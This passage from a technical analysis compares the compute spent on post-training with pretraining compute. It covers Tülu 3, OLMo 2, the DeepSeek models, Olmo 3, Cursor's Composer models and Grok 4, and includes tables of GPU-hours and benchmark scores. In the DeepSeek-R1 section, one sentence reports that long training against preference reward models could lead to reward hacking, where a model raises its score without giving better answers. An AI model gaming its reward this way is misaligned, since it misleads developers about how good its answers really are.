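The table gives H100 GPU-hours for the final runs. For example, SFT of the 8-billion-parameter model took 6 hours on 32 GPUs, and RLVR took 65 hours on 8 GPUs.

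| Stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 | about 18,500 (estimate) |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 | about 7,000 (estimate) |
| Reward model | 72 | reused | reused |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 | 11,776 |
| Total | 864 | 7,296 | about 37,300 |

The 405B column combines the reported RLVR run (46 hours on 256 GPUs) with estimates for SFT and DPO that multiply the 70B hours by 405/70. These estimates could be too low, because SFT took 17 times as many hours at 70B as at 8B, with only about nine times as many parameters. If efficiency halved again at 405B, the total would be about 63,000 GPU-hours.

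At $2 per GPU-hour, the three totals come to about $1,700, $14,600 and $75,000. These figures exclude all trial runs and the compute that GPT-4o and other models used to write and judge the training data.

RLVR accounts for 60 percent of the GPU-hours at 8B. At 70B, SFT took slightly more GPU-hours than RLVR. If both RLVR runs completed the number of answers in their settings (100,000 at 8B and 400,000 at 70B), each answer took about 19 GPU-seconds on the small model and 26 on the large one. A model nine times as large should have needed far more GPU time per answer, so the small model's GPUs must have done much less useful arithmetic per hour.

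The FLOP count for the 8B run leads to the same conclusion. PPO trained on each batch four times, so each token took 54N FLOP: 2N each for generation, the reference pass and the value pass, and 48N for the updates. Even if every prompt and answer had reached its limit of 2,048 tokens, the run would have needed only 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 10 percent of what eight H100s can do in 65 hours. SFT would have used 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, so RLVR was probably the largest stage in GPU-hours but not in FLOP.

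*Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), Ai2's announcement of the 405B model, reports how long each step of one RLVR iteration took. Sixteen GPUs generated answers for about 550 seconds, copying the new weights took 25 seconds, and 240 GPUs trained for 1,500 seconds. If these steps ran one after another, the run's 75 iterations would take 43 hours, close to the reported 46. Generation needed only a sixteenth of the cluster because answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. Even if every answer ran to that limit, training on the 1,856 answers in each iteration would use only about 5 percent of the training GPUs' peak speed.

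For the 8B and 70B models, the team released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the end of the RLVR run. Producing the released weights therefore took fewer GPU-hours than the table lists. The team still needed the rest of the 8B run to choose a checkpoint, because it evaluated the model every 100 steps and could pick the best version only after seeing later ones. Ai2 describes the released 405B model as the last checkpoint saved. The team had planned 300,000 answers for this run but ran short of compute after about 139,000.

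### The share of Llama 3.1's pretraining

The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists the total GPU time needed to train each of the three model sizes. The card covers both the base models and Meta's own assistants but gives only one figure per size, so the hours may include some post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and the developer keeps the best for training.

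A second estimate uses token counts. Meta gives about 15 trillion pretraining tokens for each model, and glennklockwood.com's *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes, lists training speeds of 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second per GPU. The lower half of the next table applies the 6ND rule and a speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU to all three sizes.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
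| Tülu 3 post-training, GPU-hours | 864 | 7,296 | about 37,300 |
| GPU-hours on the model card | 1.46 million | 7.0 million | 30.84 million |
| Post-training share | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| GPU-hours estimated from tokens | 0.50 million | 4.4 million | 25 million |
| Post-training share | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.15% |

The share doubles from the smallest model to the largest with the model card's hours as the denominator, but barely changes with the token estimate. The two denominators differ most at 8B, where the card's figure is nearly three times the estimate. Restarts, slower training on small models, and Meta's own post-training could explain some of the gap. But if a tenth of the card's hours went to post-training, removing them would raise the 8B share only from 0.059 to 0.066 percent.

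The three stages of post-training took less than 0.2 percent as much compute as pretraining, or about 0.2 percent if the 405B runs were as inefficient as feared. This share is similar to DeepSeek-V3's and roughly a tenth of InstructGPT's. The difference from InstructGPT is again largely due to longer pretraining, since Meta used 50 times as many tokens as OpenAI had for GPT-3.

### What each stage improved

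The next table shows the GPU-hours for each stage and the average benchmark score after it. The averages cover twelve benchmarks for the two smaller models and ten for the largest, so they are comparable only within a column. They include a safety score, which fell after SFT for both smaller models.

| Stage | 8B hours | 8B average | 70B hours | 70B average | 405B hours | 405B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
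| SFT | 192 | 60.6 | 3,200 | 72.6 | about 18,500 | 77.5 |
| DPO | 80 | 64.7 | 1,216 | 76.2 | about 7,000 | 79.6 |
| RLVR, with reward model | 592 | 65.1 | 2,880 | 76.2 | 11,776 | 80.7 |

At 8B, DPO took about 20 GPU-hours per point gained in average score, and RLVR took about 1,500. This comparison puts RLVR at a disadvantage because it trained the 8B model for only three of the benchmarks. The individual benchmark scores below are for each model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise constraints, HumanEval tests coding, and AlpacaEval 2 rates chat answers.

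| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |

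The gain from SFT is hard to measure because there is no matching average score for the base model before SFT. The best available comparison is with Tülu 2, an older SFT dataset that the team also used to train Llama 3 models. Tülu 2 gave averages of 48.3 at 8B and 63.6 at 70B, against 60.1 and 72.6 for the new dataset. Removing the mathematics data from SFT at 8B lowered GSM8K from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5, while most other scores changed little. The mathematics data made up 36 percent of the examples, so training on it took perhaps 70 GPU-hours.

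AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, accounts for about half of DPO's total gain at 8B and 70B and nearly nine-tenths at 405B. Excluding that benchmark, DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points at 8B and 1.8 at 70B. As with Zephyr, GPT models judged both the preference data and the chat benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect preferences the GPT models share.

DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points but raised its score on DeepMind Mathematics, a test the team kept aside during development, by only 0.7. One cause seems to be that the models had learned to write answers in the notation MATH requires, even when other tests didn't call for it. RLVR added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Mathematics, so its small gain carried over better. Across all the held-out tests in this comparison, the 8B average rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70B average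 rose from 41.0 after SFT to 44.4 after DPO and did not change after RLVR.

Scores also vary with the random seed, which changes details such as the order of the data. The team ran SFT on the 70B model with three seeds, got averages from 70.0 to 72.6, and kept the best model. Five runs of the 8B model varied by only 0.3 points, but RLVR's average gain at that size was only 0.4. The 3.3-point gain on GSM8K, which RLVR targeted, is better evidence that RLVR worked.

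The 70B result probably understates what RLVR can do at that size. The model barely moved from its starting point, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate. They had tried a higher rate, but the model moved too far and its average score dropped. The starting model's GSM8K score also left little room for improvement.

As Ai2 reports, RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405B than at the smaller sizes. The 405B model gained 7.4 points, more than 5 of them in the first 25 steps, a third of the run. But DPO had lowered its score by 3.5 points, so part of the gain only reversed that loss. The 405B run also trained only on MATH problems, whereas the smaller models divided their training among three tasks. A larger model may respond better to RLVR, but these runs can't separate the effect of size from that of the training data.

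### OLMo 2: pretraining and mid-training

The pretraining mixture for OLMo 2 contains about 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95 percent of them from the web. The two larger models were trained on parts of the mixture more than once.

| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 3.90 trillion | 5.0 trillion | 6.06 trillion |
| Mid-training tokens | 150 billion | 600 billion | about 600 billion |
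| FLOP for both stages | 1.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Mid-training consisted of several runs from the same pretrained model, each with the data in a different order, and the resulting weights were averaged. The 7B model had three runs of 50 billion tokens. The larger models each had three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. All of these runs count toward the compute total because each contributed to the base model.

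### Estimating OLMo 2's post-training

Walsh and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 recipe with two changes. They replaced some of the preference data so that the answers came from models with permissive licences, and they ran RLVR in several stages. Tülu 3's dataset sizes and settings can therefore give a rough estimate of the compute. The calculation below assumes that every sequence reaches its maximum length, and divides each stage's compute by 6N to express it as an equivalent number of pretraining tokens.

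- SFT: 939,344 examples × 2 passes × 4,096 tokens = 7.7 billion tokens. At 6N FLOP each, they equal 7.7 billion pretraining tokens.
- DPO: 334,302 pairs × 2 answers × 2,048 tokens = 1.4 billion tokens. At 8N each, they equal 1.8 billion.
- RLVR: 100,000 answers × 4,096 tokens, including the prompts = 0.41 billion tokens. At 54N each, they equal 3.7 billion.

Together, the three stages use about as much compute as pretraining on 13.2 billion tokens. An extra RLVR stage of the same size would add the equivalent of at most 3.7 billion tokens, or 0.09 percent of the 7B model's pretraining compute.

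We can also estimate post-training compute from Tülu 3's GPU-hours. They total 108 per billion parameters at 8B and 104 at 70B, so 105 is a reasonable figure for the sizes in between. The next table compares this with the GPU-hours OLMo 2's pretraining would take on H100s at 400 trillion FLOP per second.

| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from token counts | 0.33% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| Post-training at 105 GPU-hours per billion parameters | 735 | 1,365 | 3,360 |
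| Pretraining and mid-training, estimated GPU-hours | 125,000 | 319,000 | 903,000 |
| Share from GPU-hours | 0.59% | 0.43% | 0.37% |

The GPU-hour shares are nearly twice as high, mainly because the GPUs were idle for much of Tülu 3's RLVR runs. Both methods give a higher share for OLMo 2 than for Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, because OLMo 2 7B was pretrained on 4.05 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion. The same amount of post-training is therefore almost four times as large a share of pretraining for OLMo 2 7B.

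### A clearer line between the stages

The pretraining compute figure is clearer for OLMo 2 than for Tülu 3. Walsh and colleagues give exact token counts for pretraining and mid-training and compute the FLOP from those tokens alone, so the figure excludes any training of the developer's own assistant. The post-training estimate still uses counts taken from other sources, so the estimated shares are less certain than the pretraining totals.

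Post-training's share also depends heavily on where pretraining is taken to end. If mid-training counted as post-training, the 7B model's share would rise from 0.33 to 4.2 percent, and the 13B model's from 0.24 to about 12 percent. Moving only the instruction data would also matter. The collection from which the team sampled its mid-training data contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a set of instructions with answers, and training on all of it once would take more compute than the entire post-training estimate. Tülu 3's SFT data include 89,982 prompts from a version of the same set, so similar examples count as pretraining in one place and post-training in another. For Llama 3.1, outsiders can't check how much instruction data went into the base model.

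OLMo 2 also reports scores for the base model, which Tülu 3's averages don't include. The table compares each base model with its fully post-trained version, OLMo 2-Instruct.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5 → 85.1 | 75.1 → 87.4 | 78.8 → 87.6 |
| MMLU | 63.7 → 61.3 | 67.5 → 68.5 | 74.9 → 77.3 |
| DROP | 60.9 → 60.5 | 70.7 → 71.5 | 74.3 → 78.0 |

The two sets of scores used different prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. GSM8K scores rose much more, by 9 to 18 points, which is consistent with a recipe that trains directly on similar problems. Knowledge and reading comprehension scores changed far less. From smallest to largest, the post-trained models averaged 56.5, 63.5 and 68.8 across ten benchmarks. The recipe was nearly the same for all three, so the 12-point spread came mostly from the size and pretraining of the base model. That spread is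 larger than the combined gain from DPO and RLVR at any size of Tülu 3.

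## Reasoning models with published figures: DeepSeek and Olmo 3

Tülu 3's answers during RLVR had to stay within about 2,000 tokens, and all of its post-training used at most roughly 0.2 percent as much compute as pretraining. Reasoning models can write answers ten times as long. RLVR on such answers raised the share to about 5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, over 10 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 14 percent for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think. All three figures depend heavily on which runs they include.

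### The compute for one problem

RLVR takes more compute than SFT or DPO mainly because the model writes many answers to each problem and then trains on all of them. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek uses, needs a group of answers because it judges each one against the others. If the answers to a problem earn rewards r_1 to r_G, answer i gets this advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in 16 is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the problem. Larger groups make this less likely but require the model to generate more text.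 A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time fails every attempt in 66 percent of groups of 4 and 19 percent of groups of 16.

When a simple program does the grading, GRPO needs this much compute for G answers of L tokens on average and N active parameters:

compute per problem ≈ G × L × (2N + 2N + 6N) = 10NGL

The terms in brackets are generation, the reference pass and the update. One example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it started from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, and wrote 16 answers to each problem. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 in the last fifth of the run. An average length of 8,000 tokens is a reasonable guess, because the answers that DeepSeek later collected for SFT averaged 6,094 tokens in mathematics and 7,436 in coding.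 With that guess, the formula gives 10 × 37 billion × 16 × 8,000 = 4.7 × 10^16 FLOP per problem.

The table compares this with SFT and DPO on the same model.

| Training on one problem | FLOP | Relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, two answers of 500 tokens | 3.0 × 10^14 | 0.17 |
| SFT, one answer of 8,000 tokens | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1 |
| DPO, two answers of 8,000 tokens | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2.7 |
| RLVR, 16 answers of 8,000 tokens | 4.7 × 10^16 | 27 |

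RLVR takes 160 times as much compute per problem as DPO on short chat answers. Longer answers account for a factor of 16, and the number of answers and the extra steps account for the remaining factor of 10.

The difference in GPU time is larger still. At 40 percent utilization, one GPU would need two minutes for 4.7 × 10^16 FLOP. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It went through 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps, which comes to 18 GPU-minutes per problem. If attention is left out of the count, the GPUs ran at only about 4 percent of their peak speed, or 9 percent if the answers averaged 16,000 tokens.

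Long answers make generation especially inefficient. For every answer in progress, the GPU stores data about all the earlier tokens, so it can work on fewer long answers at once than short ones. Processors can also stand idle when answers vary in length. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and then split them into 16 batches for training. If one answer ends after 500 tokens and another runs to 32,768, some processors may have nothing to do until the long one finishes.

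R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer throughout, so later steps probably took more compute than early ones. At an average of 8,000 tokens per answer, the run needed about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 percent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Measured in GPU-hours, the share was 3.6 percent.

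### DeepSeek-V3: 5,000 GPU-hours and a borrowed skill

DeepSeek's post-training figures start very low. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training used 0.19 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining, or 0.18 percent if pretraining includes context extension. Pretraining used 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so 5,000 GPU-hours would cover about 28 billion tokens at the same rate.

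The 5,000 hours don't include the compute used to train the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning ability. In this distillation, DeepSeek trained V3 on data produced with the help of the R1-series model. R1-Zero, R1 and R1's SFT data took 147,000 GPU-hours. Counting all of that toward V3's post-training would raise its share to 5.5 percent.

That would overstate V3's post-training compute, because DeepSeek developed R1 as a separate model and may have used an earlier version of it as V3's teacher. R1 also started from V3's base model and reused part of V3's SFT data, so the accounts overlap in both directions. The 5,000 GPU hours are a fair figure for training the released weights, but a developer with the same base model and no reasoning model to learn from couldn't have produced V3 with that much compute.

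### DeepSeek-R1: between 0.7 and 5 percent

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The accompanying DeepSeek report breaks down the cost. The shares below are fractions of the 2.783 million GPU-hours that V3's base model took, including context extension.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Share of pretraining |
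|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

The total is $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek describes R1's training as taking "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours" on 512 GPUs. The table uses 80 hours, but four full days would be 96 hours, which would add about 8,000 GPU-hours.

R1's share is 1.5 percent without R1-Zero's compute and 5.3 percent with it. The smaller figure is a better measure of the compute needed to train R1, since R1 didn't inherit R1-Zero's weights and someone repeating the recipe could skip R1-Zero. The larger figure is a better measure of the compute needed to develop R1, because DeepSeek could hardly have known in advance that the recipe would work. DeepSeek learned from R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could produce long reasoning without human examples. In R1, it then corrected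 R1-Zero's faults, which included answers that were hard to read and that mixed English with Chinese.

Even the 41,000 hours include weights that DeepSeek threw away. R1's training had four main stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on about 805,000 examples, most of them correct answers sampled from the model of stage 2.
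4. A second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek started stage 3 from the V3 base model again, so only the last two stages directly produced R1's released weights. The first two stages contributed through their model's answers, which R1 was trained on. The SFT examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them for two or three passes, or 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens. At V3's pretraining speed, this takes 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. If each reinforcement learning step used as many GPU-hours as in R1-Zero, the 1,700 steps took about 16,600 GPU-hours. Together, the last two stages took about 0.7 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

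DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of those steps. It found that longer training against preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without giving better answers. By the same estimate, the 400 steps took about 3,900 GPU-hours, part of which went to reasoning problems.

The 147,000 hours exclude DeepSeek's preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on A100 processors. The table does not list reward-model training separately, but it took little compute. DeepSeek trained the reward models for one pass on 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 labelled answers, and limited the helpfulness model to 8,192 tokens per sequence. Even if every sequence in both datasets had reached that limit, the two models would have needed about 350 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed.

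### Reasoning for the price of SFT

DeepSeek also used the 805,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families with SFT alone. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes takes about 1,200 to 1,700 H100 GPU-hours at 40 percent utilization. That is about 0.1 percent of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens.

The gain was large for so little compute. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.7 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B. But on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the distilled model scored 23.8, below Qwen 2.5's 36.7.

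A reasoning model can therefore have a very small post-training share if the compute-intensive reinforcement learning was already done on another model. An intermediate version of R1, saved after the first round of reinforcement learning, generated several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours, about three or four times as many as training one 32-billion-parameter student would take. The student's share doesn't include that compute, and other developers can reuse the resulting data or models for free.

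### DeepSeek-V3.2: more than 10 percent

In its December 2025 report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek argues that insufficient post-training compute limits the performance of open models on hard tasks, and reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. Later, it applies the 10 percent figure to reinforcement learning alone. If both statements are exact, reinforcement learning by itself exceeds 10 percent, and SFT and the rest of post-training add to that.

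If "pre-training cost" means the 2.664 million GPU-hours for V3, V3.2's post-training budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000 at $2 an hour. That is over 50 times V3's post-training figure and 1.8 times R1's total. The pretraining figure is uncertain, however, because V3.2 was developed from V3 through V3.1, with additional pretraining along the way.

The last part of that pretraining adapted the model to sparse attention. For each token, V3.2 uses a small component to pick the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to those rather than to every earlier token. At the end of a 131,072-token text, this reduces the main attention computation by a factor of 64, although the small component must still scan the whole text. This adaptation used 944 billion training tokens, about 6 percent as many as V3's original pretraining. If it counted as post-training,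 the share would rise to more than 16 percent.

Sparse attention also reduces the compute needed for long rollouts, and DeepSeek used it throughout V3.2's post-training. V3.2's answers averaged 16,000 tokens on AIME 2025 and 42,000 on Codeforces programming problems. At R1-Zero's group size, a problem with 42,000-token answers would need over five times as much compute as the earlier example, excluding attention. DeepSeek penalized long answers during training to limit the cost of running the model. V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version trained with a weaker penalty, used 77,000 tokens per Codeforces problem and reached a rating of 2701, compared with 2386 for V3.2.

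Much of the budget probably went into models that DeepSeek never released. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the V3.2 base model into a separate specialist for each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. After training on that data, the final model performed almost as well as the specialists, and thousands of further reinforcement learning steps closed the gap. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the 10 percent includes the specialists. As with R1, the share would be smaller if it covered only the training of the released weights.

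Preparing problems for reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute. V3.2 trained on about 85,000 tasks in which the model uses tools such as web search or a code interpreter. For 4,417 of them, a program generated both the task and the tools. DeepSeek kept such a task only if the model could solve it at least once in 100 attempts, so selecting those 4,417 may have taken more than 400,000 attempts.

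### The Olmo 3 ledger

DeepSeek reports V3.2's post-training budget as a percentage of pretraining compute, but gives totals for V3 and R1. Ettinger and colleagues report days and processor counts for most training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so readers can compare several ways of counting its compute.

| Stage | H100s and time | GPU-hours | Share of base training |
|---|---|---|---|
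| Pretraining | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | 976,900 | |
| Mid-training | 1,024 for 1.5 days | 36,900 | |
| Long-context training | 1,024 for 1 day | 24,600 | |
| Base model, total | | 1,038,300 | |
| SFT, one run | 256 for 36 hours | 9,200 | 0.9% |
| SFT, all four runs | 1,024 for 36 hours | 36,900 | 3.6% |
| DPO, one run | 64 for up to 18 hours | 1,200 | 0.1% |
| First reinforcement learning run | 224 (assumed) for 5 days | 26,900 | 2.6% |
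| Extended reinforcement learning | 224 for 21 days | 112,900 | 10.9% |

The team ran SFT four times in parallel, each with a different learning rate. One run would have been enough if they had known the best rate in advance. Together, the four runs used as many GPU-hours as all of mid-training.

After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension took three times as many GPU-hours as all the earlier post-training stages combined, counting one run of each. The table's figure for the first reinforcement learning run assumes 224 GPUs, the number used for the extension. That run's five days include at least one lost to instability.

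Reasoning also increased the compute needed for SFT. One Olmo 3 Think SFT run took 9,200 GPU-hours, or 288 per billion parameters, compared with 46 per billion for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. At Olmo 3's pretraining speed, 9,200 GPU-hours are enough to process 65 billion tokens, about eight times as many as Tülu 3 used. This is probably because Olmo 3 Think's SFT examples contain long reasoning, which takes many more tokens than a direct answer.

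### Three ways to count the same work

The next table gives Olmo 3's post-training share by calendar time, by one run of each stage, and by all runs. The last row assumes that the DPO sweep also had four runs.

| Basis | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 19% | 64% |
| GPU-hours, one run per stage | 3.6% | 14% |
| GPU-hours, all runs | 6.6% | 17% |

The share is by far the highest when measured in calendar days. The 21-day extension lasted almost half as long as the 47 days of base training but ran on 224 processors instead of 1,024. A small team may care most about calendar time, since post-training delayed the release of Olmo 3 Think by nine days whether or not all the processors were busy.

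Counting every run nearly doubles the share for Olmo 3 Think but adds little for Olmo 3.1, because one long run makes up most of the later model's total. The all-runs figure is slightly too high, because its denominator leaves out pretraining experiments. The team tested base-model decisions on models of up to a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. A test of that size takes about 400 GPU-hours, so a hundred of them would add 4 percent to the base model's total.

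Even the all-runs figure covers only part of the cluster's capacity. In nine days, 1,024 processors provide 221,000 GPU-hours, and the runs in the ledger used about 68,000. Evaluation accounts for some of the rest. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 12 of the SFT stage's 48 hours evaluating and merging models, and they note that reasoning models are slow to test because their answers are long. Some processors may have been used for other versions of Olmo 3 or been idle. The team's estimate of $2.75 million for all 56 days includes any idle time.

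GPU-hours also depend on the training software. Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made reinforcement learning four times as fast. With the old software, the 21-day extension would have taken about 450,000 GPU-hours, or 43 percent of base training. Reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours can therefore fall even as the amount of reinforcement learning grows.

The extra compute coincided with much higher math scores. The base models of OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B took similar amounts of compute to train and scored 31.0 and 43.8 on the MATH benchmark. After post-training, OLMo 2 scored 49.2 and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. On AIME 2024, the post-trained models scored 4.6 and 80.6. Since the base models were only 13 points apart on MATH, most of the later difference probably came from post-training, though Olmo 3's mid-training data had prepared it for this by including worked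 reasoning. On PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, the newer model did worse, scoring 30.9 compared with 37.2 for the older one.

### Open models in 2026

Xiaomi's published figure for reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a 2026 model, is $2.6 million. That is nearly nine times what DeepSeek's table gives for R1-Zero, R1 and their data combined. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 1.3 million GPU-hours, about half as many as V3's pretraining took. Xiaomi may have paid a different price, so the comparison shows only the rough scale of the spending, not MiMo's post-training share.

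Reinforcement learning took 4 percent of Gnani.AI's post-training GPU-hours, and SFT took the rest. For Olmo 3.1 Think, reinforcement learning accounts for about 93 percent of post-training compute when each stage is counted once. A developer that starts with plenty of good reasoning examples can rely mostly on SFT, as DeepSeek did for the distilled R1 models, while one trying to surpass its teacher models needs longer reinforcement learning runs.

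DeepSeek has kept working to reduce the compute that long contexts require. Its V4 report of April 2026, cited in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), is subtitled *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*. More efficient long contexts would lower the compute per rollout, but a developer can use the saved compute to generate longer answers or more of them.

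## Closed frontier models: statements and estimates

DeepSeek and the Allen Institute published enough GPU-hours and token counts for outsiders to check their calculations. Companies that keep their weights private publish much less. Since July 2025, Cursor and xAI have each claimed that post-training took about as much compute as pretraining, or more, but neither gave the GPU-hours. For most other closed models, outsiders have only estimates. The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest.

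| Kind of evidence | Model | Date | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's figure | Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | up to 567% |
| Developer's comparison, without a figure | Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | more than 100% |
| Developer's chart | Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% |
| Developer's remarks | GPT-6 Astra | August and September 2026 | none given |
| Outside estimate | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | September 2025 | about 1% for GPT-4.5, higher for GPT-5 |
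| Inference from releases | OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 | 2025 | none given |

### Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.5

The claim about Composer 1.5 is a single sentence in a blog post of 9 February 2026. Cursor doesn't name the base model there or give its size, and a small model's pretraining compute is much easier to exceed than a large one's. The company also doesn't specify whether it counted FLOP or GPU-hours.

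The post allows a rough estimate for the previous model, Composer 1. If nearly all of the post-training is reinforcement learning, and Composer 1.5 used 20 times as much of it as Composer 1, then Composer 1's post-training compute was already above 5 percent of its pretraining compute, close to DeepSeek-R1's share.

During training, Composer 1.5 also learned to write a summary when its context fills up and continue from it. On hard problems it does this several times. One rollout can therefore be much longer than the context, which raises the compute for each problem.

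Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, this time naming the base model, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of the model's compute goes into "additional training and RL". A review on the site Build Fast with AI says the chart behind this number assigns 7.5 percent each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, and the rest to Cursor's own training.

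Dividing 85 by 15 gives a share of 567 percent, but that is an upper limit. Cursor trained Composer 2, which has the same base model as Composer 2.5, with continued pretraining on code before reinforcement learning. If Composer 2.5 also had this stage, its compute should count as pretraining, which would make the share much lower.

| Continued pretraining, as part of the 85 percent | Post-training share |
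|---|---|
| None | 567% |
| 10 points | 300% |
| 35 points | 100% |
| 50 points | 54% |

Post-training therefore exceeded pretraining unless more than 35 of the 85 points, or about two-fifths of Cursor's own compute, went to continued pretraining.

The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how much compute Cursor used. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If each of the two Kimi stages used about 15 trillion tokens, each took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's part would be about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used for AI, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024. Cursor, which had never released a base model of its own, would have used nearly as much to adapt Kimi K2.5. The token count is an assumption, and the estimate also depends on Cursor having measured its percentages in FLOP.

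Cursor's figures imply that the modification used 5.7 times the original model's compute, which is 17 times the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. The continued pretraining doesn't affect this result because the guidelines count every kind of modification.

Cursor's share is high mainly because someone else had already paid for pretraining, so Cursor could spend its whole budget on later stages. Compute is a poor measure of performance, as InstructGPT's small share showed, so the chart doesn't support Build Fast with AI's conclusion that most of the model's performance is Cursor's own work.

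Cursor announced in its launch post that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the new model received the same amount of additional training as Composer 2.5, and all of it was post-training, its post-training compute would be 9 percent of its pretraining compute. To keep the share at 567 percent, Cursor would have to increase post-training compute tenfold.

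### Grok 4

xAI's July 2025 presentation of Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning compute roughly equal to pretraining compute. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a talk-show summary dated 10 July, described this as equal spending on the two stages and called it an industry first.

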